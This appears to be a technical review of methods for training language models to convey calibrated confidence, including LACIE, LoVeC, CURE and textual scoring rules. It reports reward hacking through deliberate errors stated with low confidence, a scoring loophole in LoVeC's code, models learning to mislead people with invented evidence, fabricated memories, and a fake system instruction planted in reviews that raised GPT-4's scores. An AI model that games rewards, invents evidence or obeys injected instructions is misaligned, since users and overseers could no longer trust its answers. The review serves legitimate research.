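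Jiang and colleagues also applied the idea to biographies. Sampling and grouping 100 answers for every claim would be slow, so they finetuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples from the two question sets to rewrite a claim in one step. The instruction sets the level of certainty, from "would guess" upwards. On biographies from an extended FActScore set, the share of correct claims rose with the level of certainty requested, although the training examples included no biographies. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to biographies, because it holds only for questions like those used to set the thresholds.

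The rewriter leaves the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level shown. It keeps "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" when only a guess is required, and shortens the date to the year when the claim must be somewhat confident. When the claim must be confident, it writes that Díaz was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

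## LACIE: training on whether a listener accepts the answer

Band and colleagues' reader turns a paragraph into probabilities. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains writers using a simpler reader, which only decides whether to believe an answer. The name stands for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence, where "listener" means the reader. The answers are only one or two sentences long, so the method does not solve the problem of paragraphs with many claims. But it can train a writer's tone and use of detail, which also affect how sure an answer sounds.

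### From ten answers to preference pairs

The training data came from 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote the answers and also acted as the listener:

1. The model answers each question ten times. Its prompt asks for a response that reflects how confident it is and why.
2. A second prompt extracts the short answer, such as "John Milton", and a program checks it against the accepted answers.
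3. The program masks the short answer wherever it appears in the response.
4. The listener reads the masked response and says whether it would accept the answer. The answer counts as accepted if the listener's probability of saying "yes" is above 0.66.
5. The program pairs up responses to the same question and marks the better one in each pair, based on correctness and acceptance.
6. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the writer to make the better responses more likely.

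Stengel-Eskin and colleagues masked the answer because the listener could not ignore its own knowledge. They found that without masking, it accepted most answers when the same model had written them. With the answer hidden, the listener has to judge by the phrasing. It is prompted to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept whatever sounds confident. In the prompt's two examples, the listener accepts "I'm 100% sure" and rejects "I have no idea but I will randomly guess".

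The masking may be incomplete. It removes only exact matches of the answer, so other details in a response can still reveal it. The published prompt also has a slot for the final answer, which would undo the masking if the slot contained the real answer.

The threshold of 0.66 is the median of the listener's probabilities on the training data, so about half of the responses count as accepted, however many are correct. An accepted answer therefore sounds more confident than this model's typical answer. The threshold doesn't mean that an accepted answer is 66% likely to be right.

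### What the preference order rewards

The method ranks the four possible outcomes as follows:

| Answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Best (tied) |
| Incorrect | Rejects | Best (tied) |
| Correct | Rejects | Middle |
| Incorrect | Accepts | Worst |

To see what this order asks of a writer, give the two best outcomes a value of 1, a rejected correct answer a value of *a*, and an accepted wrong answer a value of *b*, where *b* < *a* < 1. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, acceptance is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and rejection is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*). Acceptance is better when

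*p* > (1 − *b*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*))

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, the writer should sound convincing only if its answer is more than two thirds likely to be right. (The similarity to the listener's 0.66 is a coincidence.) Because *b* is less than *a*, the threshold is always above one half, but the order alone doesn't determine its exact value. With *b* = 0, the threshold is 53% if *a* is 0.1 and 91% if *a* is 0.9. DPO uses only the ranking of each pair, so it treats these cases the same.

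A writer trained on this order therefore learns to convey whether an answer's chance of being right is above some threshold. If the threshold is two thirds, an answer with a 70% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance should both be accepted, and the writer gains nothing by wording them differently. The log score, by contrast, changes whenever the reader's probability for the correct answer changes.

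Training with listeners who have a range of thresholds would restore the incentive to convey confidence exactly. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a listener with threshold *t* loses *t* by accepting a wrong answer and 1 − *t* by rejecting a right one. If a text conveys confidence *q*, the listeners with thresholds below *q* accept the answer. The average loss across all listeners is then *q*²/2 when the answer is wrong and (1 − *q*)²/2 when it is right, which is half the Brier score.

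In practice, the mix of training pairs also matters. The order allows five kinds of pair, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 2,757 of each:

| Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | Incorrect, accepted |
| Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected |
| Incorrect, rejected | Incorrect, accepted |
| Incorrect, rejected | Correct, rejected |
| Correct, rejected | Incorrect, accepted |

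In three of the five kinds, one response is accepted and the other rejected. The rejected response is better in two of these and the accepted one in the third, so twice as many pairs favour doubt as confidence. This probably makes the writer more cautious.

The fourth kind of pair is strange because it teaches the writer to prefer the wrong answer when both answers sound unsure. A writer could get the best outcome on every question by deliberately giving a wrong answer and sounding unsure of it. Tan and colleagues observed this behaviour in models rewarded for the accuracy of their own stated confidence. The models trained with LACIE show no sign of it. Mistral 7B was correct on 59% of the questions it answered before training and 60% after. This may be partly because two kinds of pair favour a correct answer over an incorrect one, while only one kind does the opposite.

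### Results with the simulated listener

The main measure is AUROC, which shows how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Confidence here means the listener's probability of accepting the answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions for three models without chat training. "Correctness only" means DPO with pairs that prefer right answers to wrong ones and ignore the listener:

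| Writer | Training | AUROC | ECE | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1% |
| | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 13% |
| | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 10% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 13% |
| | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 33% |

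Before LACIE training, the listener could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording. After training, the listener did much better, and training for correctness alone produced only part of this gain.

The ECE results are harder to interpret. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues weighted every bin equally, however few answers it held, and left out questions the writer didn't answer, so their figures are not comparable with those of Band and colleagues. The listener's probabilities are also not forecasts of correctness, because it was prompted to judge only the phrasing. AUROC suits this setup better because it depends only on how the listener ranks the answers.

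The test used the same listener model that had produced the training data, so some of the improvement could be specific to that model. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B with Llama 3 8B as the listener instead, AUROC rose only to 0.65, although ECE fell to 0.06.

The case for LACIE is weaker for models that already had chat training. With the chat version of Llama 3 8B, AUROC was 0.72 after LACIE and 0.71 after training for correctness alone. With the 70B chat version, asking for a numerical confidence gave an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.70 and 0.15 for LACIE. The researchers note that the confidences the model gave when asked were mostly close to 0% or 100%, which can make ECE look good when a model is usually right.

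### More answers of "I don't know"

After LACIE training, Mistral 7B declined to answer about a quarter of the questions. No training example included declining, so this is a side effect, perhaps of the many pairs that favour doubt. It mostly chose sensible questions to decline. The untrained model got 33% of the declined questions right, compared with 62% of those the trained model answered. When sampled 40 times, the untrained model also gave more varied answers to the declined questions, which suggests that it was less certain about them.

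Correct answers to a third of the declined questions are still a lot to lose. Of the 1,000 test answers, the simulated listener accepted about 250 wrong ones before training and 109 after, but it also accepted fewer correct ones, 252 instead of 370. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. The chat versions of Llama 3 declined far fewer questions after LACIE, 8% for the 8B model and 5% for the 70B model.

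Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. One judge model rated whether each response was truthful and another whether it was informative:

| Training | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Correctness only | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

"I don't know" makes no false claim but usually gets no credit for information. The share of uninformative responses rose by only 9 percentage points, so they can explain at most about a third of the 28-point gain in truthfulness. The rest must come from informative responses, either because more of them were correct or because the judge was more lenient towards hedged errors.

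### The human test

To find out whether people respond as the simulated listener does, the researchers chose 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which the untrained Mistral 7B had answered correctly. Five crowdworkers judged the answers from both versions of the model, which the task presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers discarded judgements on questions to which the worker already knew the answer. That left 79 judgements for the untrained model and 78 for the trained one:

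| Writer | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B after LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted 76% of the untrained model's wrong answers but 41% of the trained model's. They accepted right answers about as often after training (81%) as before (84%).

The first result is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 15 to 55 percentage points. For right answers, the data are compatible with a change between a 20-point loss and a 15-point gain. The simulated listener's acceptance of right answers fell by 21 points, from 76% to 55%, and the human test is too small to show that people avoid most of this loss.

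Only five workers judged the answers, about 40 each, and one person's judgements are not really independent. The two answers to a question could also go to different workers, so an unusually strict worker could make one version of the model look better than the other. The test included no model trained for correctness alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from including a listener. Some of the rejected answers may also have been "I don't know", which people can reject without judging the tone.

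The instructions were also inconsistent. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues told workers that the team would gain 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lose 1 for accepting a wrong answer, and lose half a point for rejecting a right one. Under these rules, the formula above gives a threshold of 4/7, or about 57%. But the instructions also told workers to reject answers that were less than 50% likely to be right, and their pay did not depend on the score. We don't know what threshold the workers used, though it was presumably the same for both models.

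### Tone and detail

People judge confidence by more than explicit statements of it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take statements without hedges as confident. Training a model to add an accurate confidence percentage doesn't change the tone of the rest of its answer. LACIE can change the tone because the listener responds to the wording of the whole answer.

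To see which cues the writer had learned, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues labelled 100 responses without knowing which version of the model had written them. After training, the model gave slightly more detail in correct answers and less in incorrect ones, and it hedged more when it was wrong. When asked which film benefited from the song "Gangsta's Paradise", the untrained model confidently named the wrong one. The trained model also guessed wrong, naming a Batman film, but added that it was not too sure. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model correctly answered "December", explained "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and gave its confidence as 100%.

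That tone accurately reflects the model's confidence, though some users would find it rude. Invented evidence is a more serious problem. The untrained model said it was confident about Pearl Harbor because it remembered reading about the attack in school. The researchers found such backstories both before and after training, and they acknowledge that LACIE does nothing about them being untrue. Training compares only the short answer with the answer key, so a response counts as a success even if a made-up memory helps the listener accept a correct answer.

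The answer key does protect against a worse outcome, in which the writer learns to make wrong answers convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. The reward was a model's prediction of human approval, with no check on correctness. The trained model was hardly more accurate, but people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, compared with 41.0% before training. It had learned to cherry-pick and invent evidence. LACIE ranks an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome, so its training discourages this behavior wherever the answer key exposes the error.

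The more closely detail tracks correctness, the more it informs readers rather than just persuading them. In ordinary model output, detail may not track correctness at all. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and maths problems. They conclude that explanations supporting the answer are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures are a little more favourable to these explanations, because adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers (from 61% to 75%) more than acceptance of wrong ones (from about 53% to 58%). When the explanation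 gave arguments on both sides, people accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 participants, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A confident tone can also discourage people from checking the reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a scene, with reasoning that often contained a planted error. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39%, but it hardly changed how much people agreed with the judgement or trusted the model. If the same is true of trivia, a LACIE-trained writer's confident tone could make people less likely to notice a false explanation attached to a correct answer.

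### Later comparisons

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, retrained LACIE on three newer models, using questions from HotpotQA. They compared it with their own method, which trains a model's stated confidence directly on a version of the Brier score. The averages below cover five sets of questions, four of which were unlike the training data. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

| Model | No training | LACIE | ConfTuner |
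|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277, 0.592 | 0.239, 0.623 | 0.108, 0.674 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.378, 0.616 | 0.340, 0.646 | 0.287, 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439, 0.522 | 0.368, 0.580 | 0.188, 0.681 |

LACIE helped all three models modestly. When the models had to express confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", LACIE's average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53, below the untrained model's in two of the three cases. These tests favour ConfTuner because they measure the confidence a model states, whereas LACIE trains the impression an answer makes on a listener. Still, they show that learning to sound appropriately confident doesn't reliably teach a model to report its confidence on a given scale.

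Li and colleagues also object that LACIE labels answers as confident or unconfident using a model's judgement, which they call inaccurate. The objection is valid if the listener model's judgements of confidence differ from people's. It doesn't affect the correctness labels, which come from the answer key.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained Llama 3 8B to state a confidence from 0 to 10, using the log score as the reward. On TriviaQA they report an ECE of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.86, and compare these with LACIE's published 0.12 and 0.72. The comparison is rough because they did not rerun LACIE, and its figures come from a listener's probabilities and a differently weighted ECE. Neither study tested whether people make better decisions with the resulting answers.

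*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a listener for a different purpose, training a model to predict which of two images people prefer. The listener is a second model that reads the first one's reasoning. The first model earns a point for correct formatting, 0.5 for choosing the right image, and up to 0.25 more depending on how far its reasoning raises the listener's probability for that image above 50%. This last part uses the listener's actual probability instead of a yes/no decision, but it rises linearly with that probability, so it favours reasoning that sounds certain over reasoning that conveys the right amount of doubt.

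*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), a later paper by the LACIE team, trained models as listeners. Models trained only to resist wrong arguments also stopped accepting right ones, and models trained only to accept right arguments became easier to mislead. Training on both kinds of argument gave the best overall accuracy.

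## Scoring each statement's confidence against a fact-checker, without a reader

LACIE and the method from Band and colleagues both need a reader because the writer expresses its confidence in prose. If the writer instead attaches a number to each statement, a program can compare that number directly with a fact-checker's verdict. The fact-checker then judges every statement in a paragraph, whereas Band and colleagues' reward depended on a single answer.

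### A confidence tag after every sentence

LoVeC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a writer to end each sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model reads the sentence alongside evidence from Wikipedia or a web search, and grades it from 0 (completely wrong) to 10 (completely right). Dividing both numbers by 10 gives the confidence *c* and the grade *f*. The reward for a text is

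λ × average over sentences of [1 + (*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)) / *R*]

Here λ and *R* are constants that set the scale. If a sentence is entirely right or entirely wrong, the term in the inner brackets is the ordinary log score. For any grade, this term is highest when *c* equals *f*.

One of the published sample texts describes Stiff Person Syndrome, a rare disease. Suppose the fact-checker gives three of its sentences the following grades:

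| Sentence | Tag | Grade | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The syndrome is a rare autoimmune disorder | 8 | 10 | −0.22 |
| A lack of dopamine causes it | 4 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Doctors commonly treat it with antibiotics | 2 | 0 | −0.22 |

The average is −0.32. With the constants in the published code (λ = 10 and *R* ≈ 6.91), the reward is 9.54. If the writer had tagged all three sentences with 8, the average would have been −1.15 and the reward 8.34. False statements lower the reward only slightly if the writer gives them low confidence.

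The code also raises each sentence's reward to the power of 1.5 to make good and bad tags differ more, so the reward is no longer exactly proper. For a sentence with a 70% chance of being right, the confidence with the highest expected reward is about 72%, but this hardly matters when tags come in steps of 10%.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in two ways, with GRPO and with DPO. GRPO used this reward, with a frozen copy of the model as the fact-checker because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. DPO used pairs of texts with identical sentences, tagged with GPT-4o's grades in the preferred version and with random wrong grades in the rejected one.

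GPT-4o did all the grading in the tests. GRPO training used a different model as the judge, which gives some protection against reward hacking. Two people also graded 312 sentences, and the rank correlation between their average grades and GPT-4o's was 0.88. The correlation between the two people's grades was 0.91.

### Calibration when a sentence is half right

When a sentence can be graded between 0 and 10 for correctness, a confidence of 50% is ambiguous. It could mean an even chance that the whole sentence is right, or certainty that half of it is. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this ambiguity in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* and propose that a model give a probability for each level of correctness. If the model gives many answers a 30% chance of being half right, 30% of those answers should be half right.

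Their soft-label calibration error, ECE-M, computes an ordinary ECE for each level *s* and weights it by how often that level occurs:

ECE-M = Σ P(*Y* = *s*) × E|P(*Y* = *s*, given *h*) − *h*|

Here *Y* is the actual level of correctness and *h* is the model's probability for level *s*. The measure ignores the distance between levels, so Huang and colleagues also report the correlation between expected and actual correctness.

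Because a LoVeC tag is a single number rather than a set of probabilities, Zhang and colleagues presumably use a simpler version of ECE-M, one that compares the average tag with the average grade in each bin. Under their reward, a sentence with one true and one false detail should get the same tag, 5, as a sentence with an even chance of being entirely true, so a user who sees the 5 can't tell which case applies.

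### Results on biographies

The tests had two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes the text and the tags together. In the other setting, it tags a fixed text one sentence at a time, so that different methods can be compared on the same sentences. The main baseline was LUQ, which samples several answers to a request and uses how much they agree as the confidence score.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies of 183 people, in percent. The Brier score here is the squared difference between tag and grade:

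| Method | Text | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | Fixed | 20.0 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| Supervised finetuning | Free-form | 16.6 | 26.1 | 58.9 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | Free-form | 10.1 | 11.1 | 68.7 |
| LoVeC with DPO | Free-form | 9.2 | 6.1 | 67.4 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | Fixed | 8.5 | 4.2 | 64.7 |
| LoVeC with DPO | Fixed | 9.0 | 7.3 | 65.6 |

The training requests covered a wide range of topics that chatbot users had asked about, so the results on biographies show that the skill carries over. Supervised finetuning on the same grades did much worse than either kind of reinforcement learning.

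LoVeC has an advantage in the comparison with LUQ because it learned from thousands of graded sentences, while LUQ's agreement scores were never adjusted to match such grades. A simple correction fitted to the same data could remove much of LUQ's calibration error. It would not change the rank correlation, where LoVeC leads by only one or two points on the fixed text. Averaging LUQ's scores with the DPO model's tags raised the correlation to 72.5, so the two methods seem to pick up partly different information.

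LoVeC's speed advantage is clearer. With Gemma 2 9B, free-form tagging of 792 texts was about 20 times faster than LUQ, because the model writes each text only once.

### Reasoning about claims before writing

*Think Through Uncertainty*, from April 2026, works with single claims instead of sentences. In its method, CURE, the model first reasons about a request, then lists the claims it could make with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. It drops claims below a chosen threshold and writes the answer from the rest, with their confidences shown. Training has three stages:

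1. *Format.* The model imitates examples in which a larger model has corrected the confidences using fact-checks. GRPO then rewards it for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. *Calibration.* The larger model corrects the confidences in the writer's own lists of claims, and DPO teaches the writer to prefer the corrected version. The claims are the same in both versions.
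3. *Factuality.* GRPO gives 0.4 for each correct claim and −0.6 for each incorrect one. This update skips the text that expresses confidence, so as not to disturb the calibration.

With these rewards, a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to be right.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. FactBench is a set of requests based on real conversations with chatbots:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
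|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | After stage 1 | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| | After stage 2 | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| | After stage 3 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |
| Biographies | Untrained | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.691 |
| | After stage 3 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 |

The gain in accuracy is large. On biographies, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning for factuality alone reached only 47.1%. The evidence on calibration is much weaker. The calibration stage made the model better at ranking its claims, but ECE and the Brier score got slightly worse. If the figures all cover the same claims, a model that gave every FactBench claim a confidence of 84.4% would have a Brier score of 0.132, much better than CURE's 0.195.

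On biographies, the trained model is worse than the untrained one on all three measures of confidence. According to the paper, the untrained model looks well calibrated because it is often wrong and gives uniformly low confidence. That could explain its ECE but not its AUROC, which would be 0.5 if its confidence were uniform. However, the untrained model's confidences came from its internal probabilities, which don't appear in its text.

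### Can one reward train both accuracy and confidence?

CURE separates the stages because training for factuality and calibration together had worked badly. Adding a Brier term to the factuality reward left about 95% of the model's confidences above 0.9. The paper gives two reasons. First, as training makes more claims correct, high confidence becomes a safe choice for all of them. Second, GRPO compares whole answers containing different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims are right, and only slightly how well the confidences fit. The pairs used in DPO avoid this by keeping the claims fixed.

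However, the case against joint training depends on AUROC. The best joint run reached an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.667 for CURE. Several joint runs had better (lower) Brier scores than CURE's 0.195, the best being 0.181.

The joint reward itself also encouraged the model to add false claims and give them a confidence of 0. Each claim earned 1 if correct, plus 1 minus its Brier score, minus 0.6, so each of these false claims earned 0.4. Another joint reward might have done better. In LoVeC, where the confidence term far outweighs the bonus for correctness, GRPO lowered ECE-M from 15.2% to 2.5% on fixed texts like those used in training.

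### Flagging doubtful claims in words

Fact-checks can also help train a model to express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a model's answers into claims, check them, and have GPT-4o rewrite some of the false ones as admissions such as "I am not sure when she was born". They reassemble the claims into answers and finetune the model on them. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer these answers to the originals, and to prefer the originals to versions that express doubt about true claims.

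On biographies, the share of Llama 3 8B's unhedged claims that were correct rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, and the number of false claims per text fell from 20.4 to 4.8. Yang and colleagues tested the expressions of doubt by turning each one into a short question. The model got 71% of these questions wrong, so most of its doubts were justified.

Models seldom express uncertainty in long answers on their own. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for this behavior, typically found rates of around 1%. LoGU treats each claim as either known or unknown, so a model that is 40% sure of a birth year learns to leave it out, although a reader could have used the year with "40%" attached.

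*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) applies a similar split to the model's reasoning. The model labels each step "reliable" or "unreliable", and its final answer leaves out or tones down what came from unreliable steps. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised a combined score for accuracy and detail from 61.5 to 71.8 on average over five benchmarks, compared with 68.0 for reinforcement learning on the same score.

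### When a false statement pays

A writer scored only on its confidence in its own statements can raise its score by making deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues showed in July 2026 that adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if that reward is large enough relative to the score for confidence.

If a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier score counts double, trying to answer pays only when the model is more than 50% sure. With the log score at its ordinary weight, the threshold is 65%. Below these levels, a deliberate error does better. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on questions that come with source texts, some of which the researchers had removed:

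| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and log score at 0.19 weight | 62.7% | 20.9% |

The loss was proportionally largest on hard questions, which is what we would expect if the model gives up where its confidence is lowest. Lowering the weight of the log score to 0.19 prevented this. In theory, the lower weight works as long as confidence can't fall below about 0.5%.

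LoVeC's published code can be exploited in the same way. A correct sentence earns a bonus of 1.5 points, but the confidence term is worth up to 31.6, and a completely false sentence tagged with confidence 0 gets all of it. If sentences are either entirely right or entirely wrong, an honest sentence earns more on average than a deliberately false one tagged 0 only when the model's confidence in it is at least 95%.

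The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this loophole. Its average factuality grade on the main test set was 0.73, compared with 0.72 before training, and its texts were about the same length. Perhaps the model rarely writes statements it could confidently label false, so one pass through the training requests gave few chances to reinforce the behavior. Longer training could make it more likely. The DPO version doesn't have this loophole, because both texts in a pair contain the same sentences.

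### How GRPO can turn honest forecasts into overconfident ones

Even a proper reward can train the wrong behaviour if the training algorithm distorts it. Standard GRPO compares the rewards of a group of answers and divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes forecasts of yes/no outcomes overconfident. They trained Qwen3-4B with a log score to predict the results of gene experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was about the same.

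Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to several possible outcomes. They show that for large groups, training pulls the forecast towards a distorted target. This target is each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of the scores the group would get if that outcome occurred, rescaled so that the values add up to 1.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the group's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. Small differences between forecasts change the log score 7/3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the spreads of the scores are in the ratio 7 to 3. Dividing each outcome's probability by its spread gives 70/3 = 23.3 for the event happening and 30/7 = 4.3 for it not happening. Rescaling these to add up to 100% makes the target for the event 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the same calculation gives 93%, so they keep moving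 away from 70%. The Brier score has the same ratio and causes the same drift.

With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. Ye and colleagues tested this on a 106-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. The division made both the Brier and the log score worse as training went on, whichever of them was used as the reward. Accuracy hardly changed, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the problem. Leaving out the division fixes it.

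LoVeC's GRPO uses the division, but the analysis doesn't directly apply to it. The analysis assumes that all forecasts in a group concern the same event, whereas LoVeC's texts contain different sentences with different grades. The biography results are also inconclusive, because GRPO had a larger calibration error than DPO in free-form tagging but a smaller one on fixed texts.

Overconfidence can also persist after training for other reasons. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several rewards that score each question's confidence separately, including the one from Damani and colleagues. The trained models still gave mostly high confidence scores on maths problems and were overconfident overall.

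### What is gained and lost without a reader

A fact-checker provides more information per text than a reader who answers one question. If a LoVeC paragraph has six sentences, all six affect the reward. GRPO still averages the six scores into one number, so the reward doesn't identify which tag was wrong. Confidence is also easier to measure, since a program can read the tags directly, and users can filter out sentences below a chosen confidence level.

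The drawback is that the results depend heavily on the fact-checker. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five systems that use factuality rewards. The choice of evidence source and judging model changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. One of the rewards counted any supported claim as a success, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. Amatya and colleagues did not test LoVeC or CURE, but both rely on the same kind of automated checking, though CURE penalizes irrelevant claims during training. Band and colleagues use quiz questions with known answers, so their reward requires no search for evidence and gives no credit for true but irrelevant sentences.

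Scoring the tags also doesn't involve the people who will read them. Zhang and colleagues had human annotators check facts, but nobody tested whether readers notice an "8", take it to mean 80%, or make better forecasts because of it.

No published study seems to compare the two approaches directly. Zhang and colleagues left Band and colleagues' method and LoGU out of their tests, saying that verbal expressions of uncertainty don't suit automated comparison. But Band and colleagues had already automated the evaluation of such expressions in biographies by having Claude assign a probability to every claim. Their ECE of 0.266 can't be compared with LoVeC's 11.1% because the models, fact-checkers and units graded all differ. A fair test would be to train the same model both ways and give both sets of texts to the same readers.

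## Textual scoring rules: proving that honest text scores best

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who answers in numbers gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Researchers in economics and computer science have asked under what conditions the same is true for a writer when a program scores free text.

The usual example is peer grading. Students review one another's homework in writing, and the instructor scores each review by comparing it with their own. A student who hasn't looked at the homework could still write "clear and mostly correct" and hope it scores well, but a good scoring rule would give the student nothing to gain by doing so.

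### From a review to a score

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, reduce the scoring of text to the scoring of numbers. A language model does the reading:

1. It summarizes all the instructor's reviews for one assignment into a list of points, such as "The base case is correct".
2. It marks whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree is the prior, which is what a student could predict without opening the homework.
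3. It marks the student's review in the same way, or notes that the review doesn't mention the point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the two sets of marks. Silence on a point counts as reporting the prior, so it means the same as "I don't know".

Suppose the homework is a proof by induction, and a student writes, "The base case is fine, but the induction step assumes what it is supposed to prove." The instructor agrees on both points and also finds the notation clear.

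Wu and Hartline use a "V-shaped" rule that gives the highest score for correctly reporting the rarer verdict. Giving no verdict scores 0.5. When the rarer verdict is true, reporting it scores 1 and reporting the common verdict scores 0. When the common verdict is true and has frequency *c*, reporting it scores 0.5/*c* and reporting the rarer one scores 1 − 0.5/*c*.

| Point | True of submissions | Student | Instructor | Score |
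|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case is correct | 80% | Agrees | Agrees | 0.625 |
| Induction step is correct | 60% | Disagrees | Disagrees | 1 |
| Notation is clear | 75% | Silent | Agrees | 0.5 |

The average is 0.71. If the student had guessed that the notation was clear, the guess would have earned 0.667 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 0.5, the same as silence. (The formula printed in *ElicitationGPT* swaps the scores for the two kinds of wrong report, which would make this guess worth 0.58. The version here follows Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*.)

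### When honest text is provably best

If the model reads every review correctly, the student faces an ordinary proper scoring rule, so an accurate review scores best. Wu and Hartline prove this for students who either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the prior.

That assumption leaves out the intermediate degrees of confidence that Band and colleagues wanted to train. If a student is 90% sure that the base case is correct and the prior is 80%, the V-shaped rule gives a flat statement 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.56 on average and silence 0.5. The rule has no third option, so a hedge gains nothing. The reduction could allow a third option. Lu and colleagues give the example of a reader who takes "the base case is likely correct" as a probability of 70%, which a Brier score could evaluate. But they found only flat statements and silence in their student reviews, so their experiments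 don't cover hedging.

Wu and Hartline's other theorem shows that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher on average than "I don't know", however badly the model misreads the review and whatever tricks the review contains. The model marks the review without access to the instructor's verdict on that homework, so the marks are a guess made with no information about the verdict. Under a proper scoring rule, no such guess scores higher on average than the prior.

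Asking GPT-4 to compare the two reviews and pick a score offers no such protection. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to each student review telling GPT-4 to score it slightly higher, the average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though their prompt warned of malicious content.

In the ordinary case, which lies between these two results, the student knows something and the reader makes some mistakes. Lu and colleagues state that honesty remains optimal as long as the reader misreads each point less than half the time. This is true of the V-shaped rule if the reader's only mistake is to swap "agrees" and "disagrees", but not of every proper rule.

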